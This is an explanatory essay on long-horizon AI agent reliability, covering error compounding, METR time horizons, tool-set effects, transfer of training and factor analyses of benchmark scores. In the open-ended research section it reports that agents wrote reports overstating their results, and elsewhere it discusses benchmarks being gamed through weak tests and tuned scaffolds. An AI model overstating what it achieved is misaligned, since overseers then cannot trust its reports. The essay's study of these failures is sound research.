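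A model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693. Their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by less than one point, although the second model can do tasks ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the last. As the horizon grows from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the required accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

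The same arithmetic works for several abilities. Say that the repair takes 40 steps: 20 of writing code, at 95% accuracy, 10 of searching, also at 95%, and 10 of checking results, at 97%. The chance of success is:

0.95²⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

Training that made the model perfect at writing code would raise the success rate to 44%, the most that coding practice alone could achieve. Bringing all three abilities to 99% would raise it to 67%, even though the model would still sometimes make mistakes in each. The second approach works better because it cuts the expected number of mistakes from 1.8 to 0.4, while perfect coding cuts it only to 0.8.

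Narrow training works well, however, when one ability is holding the model back. For example, if searching and checking were already 99.9% reliable, raising the reliability of code writing alone from 95% to 99% would lift the chance of success from 35% to 80%. This is probably why training on a few hundred recorded runs raised SWE-bench scores so much, since the untuned models could write code but were poor at working in a scaffold.

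### Accuracy that changes during a task

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's assumption that step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep carrying out a simple plan.

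Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but the model's accuracy started well above that and fell as the task went on.

Part of the decline came from the growing amount of text the model had to process. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce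 likely continuations may continue a pattern of mistakes as readily as any other pattern.

Self-conditioning can't have shortened the measured horizons, though, because the horizon counts only runs without a single mistake, and until its first mistake the model has no errors of its own to imitate. The effect matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often recover from an early mistake, but less easily if that mistake makes others more likely.

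Prompting models to write out their reasoning before each answer did not remove the effect. But Qwen3's thinking models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models ignored their earlier answers because they worked out each turn afresh.

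In a final test, models had to add up a list of numbers in one reply. The longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per addition, so a test of single additions would hardly have separated the three models.

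Keeping a running total is much simpler than real work, which offers many possible actions and often more than one correct plan. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their result is still good evidence that carrying out a plan reliably is a separate ability, which a model can lack even when it has all the knowledge it needs.

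### Recovering from mistakes

The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. Its effective step accuracy is then:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If p is 95% and r is 80%, the effective accuracy is 99%, and the horizon grows from about 14 steps to 69. In the 40-step repair, fixing 80% of mistakes of every kind would raise the chance of success from 16% to about 70%. This gain is far larger than perfect code writing would bring, because recovery makes up for weakness in all the other abilities. An agent that learned to notice and repair mistakes on one kind of task might therefore improve at many others. The calculation ignores the time repairs take and mistakes that no one can undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

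*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare results with. Real failures often depart from it. For example, coding agents can show signs of trouble before they fail, and failures tend to cluster at particular stages of a task. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs in which its performance collapsed and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with how much of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was full, so running out of memory does not adequately explain them.

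*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. It concludes that errors are positively correlated and that this correlation makes long tasks exponentially harder. The second conclusion doesn't follow if a single error ruins the task. If two steps are each 90% reliable, both succeed 81% of the time when errors are independent, but 90% of the time when errors always occur together. Positive correlation alone makes a flawless run more likely, so the steep decline must have another cause, such as accuracy that falls during the task.

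*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that error rates rise after a first error in coding, tool use and controlled reasoning tasks. But it cites a system that ran for a million steps by dividing the work into small pieces and controlling errors locally. Without correction, a system would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step to have even a 50% chance of finishing that many steps. Organising the work well can evidently make up for a good deal of unreliability in the model, at least when the task divides neatly.

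### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of one half, which was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

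A 50% success rate can mean that the agent has an even chance on every task or that it always solves half of them. GPT-5 fell between the two on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Over six runs of each task, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Random mistakes over many steps therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-5's failures. The tasks it never solved probably required something it couldn't do, although some may have had faulty instructions or tests.

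Differences between tasks also make it hard to tell how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) recounts that Ord first proposed that each agent has a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, and later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's success curves can't establish such a decline. Suppose half of all tasks carry a risk of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1.6%, even though the risk on each task never changed.

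Repeated runs help test whether an agent's risk of failure is constant. If the risk is a constant λ per minute, the chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is e^(−λt). The chance of completing it in both of two runs is e^(−2λt), the same as the chance of completing one equally risky task that is twice as long. In METR's original data, the five frontier models that Zhao examined succeeded in both runs more often than this rule predicts. The risk may have risen during the tasks, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, or human time may be only a loose guide to how difficult a task is for an agent. In METR's later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

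Separate evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

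METR has also tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Its tasks are private, so it has to find an outside company to run each open model without keeping the tasks. *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting may make open models look further behind than they are.

By spring 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

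Progress has been less impressive on tasks that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR added. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, so a model with a week-long horizon in software may have a much shorter one in other work.

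### Unfamiliar tools and settings

Most agentic benchmarks test one kind of work and provide only the tools for it. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) measured how models perform without that help. Their General AgentBench consists of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, which cover web search, coding, reasoning over long documents and the use of online services. Ten models each did the tasks twice, first with only the relevant tools and then with the tools for all seven benchmarks and no indication of the kind of task. The table gives the percentage scores of three of the models, with the relevant tools first and all the tools second.

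| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 45.0 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 23.1 | 10.0 → 8.9 |
| WebVoyager (search) | 76.4 → 61.5 | 45.0 → 56.9 | 49.0 → 46.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 40.0 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (coding) | 48.8 → 41.3 | 45.6 → 45.0 | 27.5 → 27.5 |
| MathHay (reasoning) | 64.0 → 64.0 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 61.3 → 24.0 |
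| Tau2-Bench (services) | 60.0 → 32.0 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 50.0 → 46.0 |
| MCP-Bench (services) | 95.9 → 59.1 | 96.1 → 72.9 | 81.6 → 67.2 |
| **Average of the four areas** | **60.9 → 47.1** | **48.4 → 45.0** | **44.4 → 32.4** |

In relative terms, GPT-5 lost 22.7% of its average score, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 7.0%. GPT-5's lead over Claude shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1. Since the tasks were the same both times, the losses must come from the larger set of tools, either because the models chose the wrong ones or because the long list of descriptions made them worse at the rest of the task. A benchmark that provides only the right tools doesn't test whether an agent can pick them out of a larger set.

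The extra tools sometimes helped. Claude's search scores rose because it found uses for tools from other benchmarks. In one case, an agent looking for a particular AI model queried a catalogue of models directly, while an agent with only web search needed six rounds of searching and found less.

Li and colleagues also tested two abilities from the repair example. When an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep working until it had used up a set amount of text. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost answers they had previously got right. In another experiment, agents made several attempts at each task. With more attempts, at least one was right more often, but the agents were poor at recognising which one. These models were therefore weak at knowing when to stop and at judging their own work, and a benchmark that scores one final answer would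 not have shown either weakness separately.

Testing agents on unfamiliar software is another way to look for missing abilities. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, a set of 100 tasks in five specialised applications, including a video editor, a circuit designer and a 3D modelling program. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise completed more than 80%. The researchers chose tasks that depend on seeing changes over time, reading diagrams and reasoning in three dimensions, so the low score could come from poor vision as much as from difficulty with new software. It is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do in an unfamiliar program that consists mostly of text.

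Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* tests agents on a long, unfamiliar board game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored well below expert players, who achieve about 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch then gave the agents detailed information about the game and all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The agents couldn't make much use of good advice over a whole game, so lack of knowledge was evidently not their main problem.

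### Open-ended research

Research calls on still more abilities, because the agent also has to decide which ideas to test and whether its results are any good. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

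AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Together, these tests cover only three research questions, and models have improved since. Their results fit the arithmetic, because strong engineering can't make up for poor judgement about what to try. They also suggest that errors of judgement are hard to recover from, since an agent that overrates its results has no reason to correct them.

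### Does practice on long tasks transfer?

If long tasks share abilities such as planning and checking, practice on one kind should help with others. The best evidence for this comes from Surge AI, which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on long office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning, and none of their 27 categories covered software. The model still gained 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair.

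According to Surge AI, every agent repeats the same loop: it sets a goal, acts, looks at the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. Office work gives practice in this loop as much as programming does. In one programming task, the repaired program had to preserve certain line-ending characters. The untrained model got this right at first, then undid its work to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model recognised that the test reflected the old behaviour and kept to the requirement. In an office task, the model had to choose only second-year courses for a student. The untrained model recognised that one course was first-year but later added it anyway while solving a different problem, whereas the trained model kept to the rule.

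Overall, the trained model made smaller changes to the code and ran tests earlier and more often. Better checking should help on almost any long task, as the recovery formula implies. If Surge AI ran all 731 public tasks once with each version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

These results call for caution, however, because Surge AI profits if buyers believe that its training data build general abilities. It picked its paired examples from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they don't show how often training made the model fail tasks it had passed before. The experiment also had no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on short office questions. If such a model improved just as much at software repair, the loop would not be the explanation.

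Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, found smaller gains from narrower practice. They trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to write small interactive web applications. After an imitation stage, they used reinforcement learning with partial credit. For example, an application that failed to run earned 0.1, while one that ran earned more than 0.2, with the exact score depending on how many requirements it met. The training program also identified the parts of the code that had probably caused each fault and adjusted the model more strongly on those parts.

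The reinforcement stage raised the model's score on MiniAppBench, the main test, from 26.85% to 41.25%. It also added 4.48 points on ArtifactsBench, a different test of web applications. Further from the training task, the gains were smaller:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 2.20 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 2.20 |
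| AA-Omniscience | Factual reliability | 1.83 |
| Multi-IF | Following instructions | 1.65 |
| AIME-26 | Competition mathematics | 0.26 |

The largest of these gains is less than a sixth of the 14.4-point gain on MiniAppBench. The comparison also starts after the imitation stage, so it would not show any general ability the model lost during that stage. Even within web applications, the score for one group, tools, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. Still, none of the five outside scores fell, a better record than most of the SWE-bench models had.

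Jin and colleagues' experiment shows how much the form of the reward matters, although it did not test agentic practice, since their model wrote each application in a single reply. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model's MiniAppBench score barely rose, reaching 27.00%. Partial credit raised it to 33.00%, and identifying the faulty code accounted for the rest of the gain. A long agentic task can go wrong in many places, so a model probably learns even less about which of its abilities failed when the reward reflects only the final result.

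Surge AI's report and Mehta and colleagues' results on coding agents together make it fairly likely that long agentic tasks share some trainable abilities. Mehta and colleagues also work for Surge AI, though, so an independent test would be valuable. Researchers could train separate copies of one model on office work, software repair and single-reply questions, with the same amount of compute for each, and then test all the copies on long tasks in a field that none had trained on.

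### Fitting a model to agentic benchmarks

A benchmark of long tasks doesn't necessarily measure broad ability. *The Horizon Gap* describes an inspection of patches that had passed the original SWE-bench. In 32.67% of cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were too weak. Removing both groups cut one leading system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Another agentic benchmark, τ-bench, counted some empty responses as successes.

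Developers can also fit the scaffold to a benchmark. According to the survey, the same model can finish longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a team that writes the scaffold's instructions, tools and recovery routines for one benchmark may raise the score without changing the model.

Long tasks also take a lot of time and money to build and run, so benchmarks tend to have few of them. With 20 tasks, as in SWE-Marathon, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so a lucky run can look like progress. The tasks in a benchmark also often resemble one another, so training on similar tasks can improve a model's skill at just that kind of long task. This may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on two sets of command-line tasks were so uneven.

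## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together, and what an average hides

A model's score on one benchmark is a very good guide to its score on another. The cases so far suggest that training for one kind of task often does little for others, so if most progress came from such training, one score would be a poor guide to another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting for how much it reasons) that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science to customer service for a simulated bank. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order.

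New models also tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best score. Such broad gains are hard to explain by narrow fitting, because training for one benchmark should not raise scores on eighteen others.

### Components and factors

Researchers use two related methods to measure how closely scores move together. Both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how spread out the models' scores are. This keeps a benchmark from counting for more just because its scores vary more, and it makes the total variance equal to the number of benchmarks.

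Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all B benchmarks correlate equally with one another, with correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

share = (1 + (B − 1) × r) ÷ B

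For twelve unrelated benchmarks, r is 0 and the first component's share is one twelfth, or 8%. When r is 0.79, the share is 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found. So the size of the first component is mostly another measure of how strongly the benchmarks correlate, and it doesn't explain why they do.

Factor analysis separates what the benchmarks share from what is peculiar to each:

score on benchmark b = λ_b × g + u_b

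Here g is the model's position on the general factor, λ_b is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on g), and u_b is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. If two benchmarks have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that g explains, which is 81% for the first and 64% for the second.

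Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so analysts need a rule for deciding which components or factors to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all of their random counterparts.

### One large dimension and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Among the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model's position on this component is therefore close to its average score.

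The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. These are its largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | A factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
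| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its overall level. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even more dominant first dimension in a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Using parallel analysis, they kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every loading was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance on each benchmark.

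The difference between half and three quarters may come partly from the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI included tests of images and video, and two of these had large negative weights in its second component. Haznitrama and colleagues left MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark, out of their ten benchmarks and used it only for a later comparison. Zhu also left it out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. A set of tests almost entirely of text will look more one-dimensional. The studies differ in other ways too. For instance, Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make its data look more uniform than they are.

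The index itself assumes a single dimension. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which resembles CAISI's item response theory but works with whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C is one unit above D, the model should score 73% on a benchmark with an α of 1 and 88% on one with an α of 2. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if all 179 models had been tested on all 38 benchmarks then in the data. The method's main attraction is that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

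They acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities and say they chose it for simplicity. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. The exceptions seem to reflect specialisation by developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

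The combined number also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. That fits the evidence that developers had tuned some models for that benchmark, although METR's data covered only about two dozen of the models.

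### Two explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately. Scores still rise together in the contingent world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

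AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, with little work specific to each task.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. This is better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if one kind of training improved everything. But it isn't conclusive either. A developer might buy data for one industry because it transfers well to others, or because customers in that industry pay enough to make even a small gain worthwhile.

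The difference matters for forecasting. In the contingent world, every improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for", so broad progress would continue only while investment did. In the deep world, cutting spending on legal or medical data would do much less harm, because work on mathematics or programming would also improve legal and medical ability.

### What a shared budget does to correlations

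A made-up example shows why we can't use correlations between scores to determine whether training on one skill improves another. Suppose five developers each want their models to have two skills, proving theorems and reading X-rays, and training on one does nothing for the other. Each skill starts at a score of 30 and rises by one point for every million dollars spent on it. The developers have very different budgets, and each splits its budget roughly in half between the two skills.

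| Developer | Budget ($ million) | Spent on proofs | Spent on X-rays | Proof score | X-ray score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 22 | 18 | 52 | 48 |
| C | 60 | 28 | 32 | 58 | 62 |
| D | 80 | 41 | 39 | 71 | 69 |
| E | 100 | 49 | 51 | 79 | 81 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.98, and the first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the last two columns would probably conclude that one ability produced both scores. A straight line fitted to the scores implies that a model with ten more points on proofs should have about ten more on X-rays. But if C spends another $10 million on proofs, its proof score rises from 58 to 68 and its X-ray score stays at 62.

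Taking budget size into account reverses the correlation. C spent $2 million less than half its budget on proofs and $2 million more than half on X-rays, and each of the other developers' deviations from an even split also cancel out. The correlation between these deviations is exactly −1, because money spent on one skill can't be spent on the other. Claudiness might weakly reflect the same tradeoff in real data, as a pattern of emphasis that shows up only after the analyst has removed the overall level.

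The example understates the case for the deep explanation because developers don't pretrain models one skill at a time. A single training run on a single objective raises scores on many benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues gave 61 models equal practice, which removed much of the effect of benchmark-specific training, the general factor grew. That is hard to explain if developers train every ability separately.

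Still, web text contains examples of almost every kind of task, so a longer pretraining run gives a model more practice at almost everything. Scores could therefore rise together because the model improves at one general ability or because it gets more practice at many separate tasks. Only controlled experiments, like those with mathematics, can show how training on one task affects others. In those experiments, training on one task improved performance on some other tasks but not all.

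### How many factors there are

If a shared cause such as model size produces the general factor, the factor should shrink when we control for that cause. Kearns tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, using results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that closely followed the models' parameter counts. According to Zhu, this factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

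Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and these determine its scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out parameter count, which makes sense for people's test scores but not for language models'. After accounting for complexity, his model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than a rival method based on principal components of known scores.

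That is a good reason not to read the first factor as intelligence, but it doesn't refute the deep explanation. Larger models may do better at everything because they have more of one underlying ability, which would then rise with size. Adjusting for size also leaves a substantial correlation of 0.48. Better training data or methods could explain it, and either could work in a deep or a contingent way.

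Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size, because the leading companies mostly keep parameter counts secret. Newer models benefit from more computing power, better data and better methods, so the date stands in for all of these. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. In a three-factor version of the analysis, adjusting for it cut the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the plausible range for this drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data don't establish that release date explains any of the factor's dominance.

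Zhu mainly asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or agentic tasks, measure anything that academic ones don't. Two tests gave different answers. In the first, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Parallel analysis kept one factor, both before and after adjusting for release date. In the second, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for the plain average of the other benchmarks.

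The improvement is small, but larger than chance would easily produce. It held for the most effective prediction methods and reversed for two less effective ones. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks, so the extra structure isn't limited to professional work. Zhu concludes that one number captures most, but not all, of the differences between models, and this seems right.

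The variation in scores that the average doesn't explain can matter a lot to a customer. If the average explains 77% of the variance, the typical error in predicting a particular score is √0.23 standard deviations, or about half of one. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an error of about 7 points, which may be more than the gap between two rival models. The average is very good at separating a 2024 model from a 2026 one, but less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

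In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many more dimensions. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, averaging scores over three wordings of each task, and factor analysis produced eight factors. With help from two language models, they named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings. The factors include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

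Tasks that look alike often loaded on different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, but GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on long-document comprehension, where the main difficulty is finding evidence. Mathematics problems and a test of faithful summaries look different, but both loaded on the precision factor. Two models with nearly equal Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

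But the number eight depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue (the amount of variance a factor accounts for) above 1, the variance of a single task, and also aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. A cut-off of 1 is lenient, because with 60 models and 44 tasks, even random scores would produce a largest eigenvalue of a little over 3. Their method also assumes that the skills are uncorrelated, which tends to spread a general factor across several specific ones. An earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors. Maimon and colleagues say they aren't claiming one correct number of skills, and their eight factors are compatible with a strong tendency for good models to be good at most things.

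### Weaknesses that the average hides

All these methods analyse differences between models, so they can't detect a weakness that every model shares. Suppose ten models all score 20% at counting objects in photographs. The scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to any factor, even though every model is bad at it.

An overall score in vision can hide differences between abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities with 2,876 questions. Eight models were run three times each before GPT-6 Astra was added. For 16% of the questions, none of the eight gave a correct answer in any run. Among counting questions, that share was 62%. GPT-6 Astra then ranked first or tied for first in 14 of the 21 abilities, but in each of the other seven, including colour perception, a model with a lower overall score beat it.

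*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by models to make intuitive judgements about images, such as whether an object would fit through a gap. Misperceiving the picture accounted for 53% of the failures and faulty abstract reasoning for only 5%. When five or more models failed the same task, typically about 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Models from competing companies therefore seem to share many blind spots.

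A more controlled comparison comes from the 156-model study, in which Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a psychological test. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models could see the full history of their moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. On the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the boxes appeared only as an image and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. It could reason about the boxes almost perfectly, but couldn't do so reliably from the image alone.

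In the same study, the total score on the psychological tests correlated strongly (0.86) with the average of eleven ordinary benchmarks, but scores on one component, puzzles made of images, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). These figures are rough because they come from about ten models, but they illustrate how a total can correlate with general capability even when one of its parts barely correlates with it.

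An average can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly.

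The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But differences between models are also much larger under the stricter rule. Kelly and colleagues compared twelve models in detail, and all of them solved at least 98.5% of the families when a single success was enough, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

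So nearly all of these models had the ability in some sense, but they differed in how dependably they used it. The second number is the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task without checking the results. Long agentic tasks also require this kind of reliability.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. In the test of hidden tokens, GPT-5 did far better when it was given the same information as text, which also suggests that vision is the main weakness.

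Humanity's First Exam exaggerates, by design, how often models fail at simple things. It used a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. Epoch AI similarly says that benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to attract attention. Such tests show that the gaps exist, but not what share of useful work they affect.

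### New proofs

The best evidence that models have real depth comes from problems nobody had solved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than standard methods give is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

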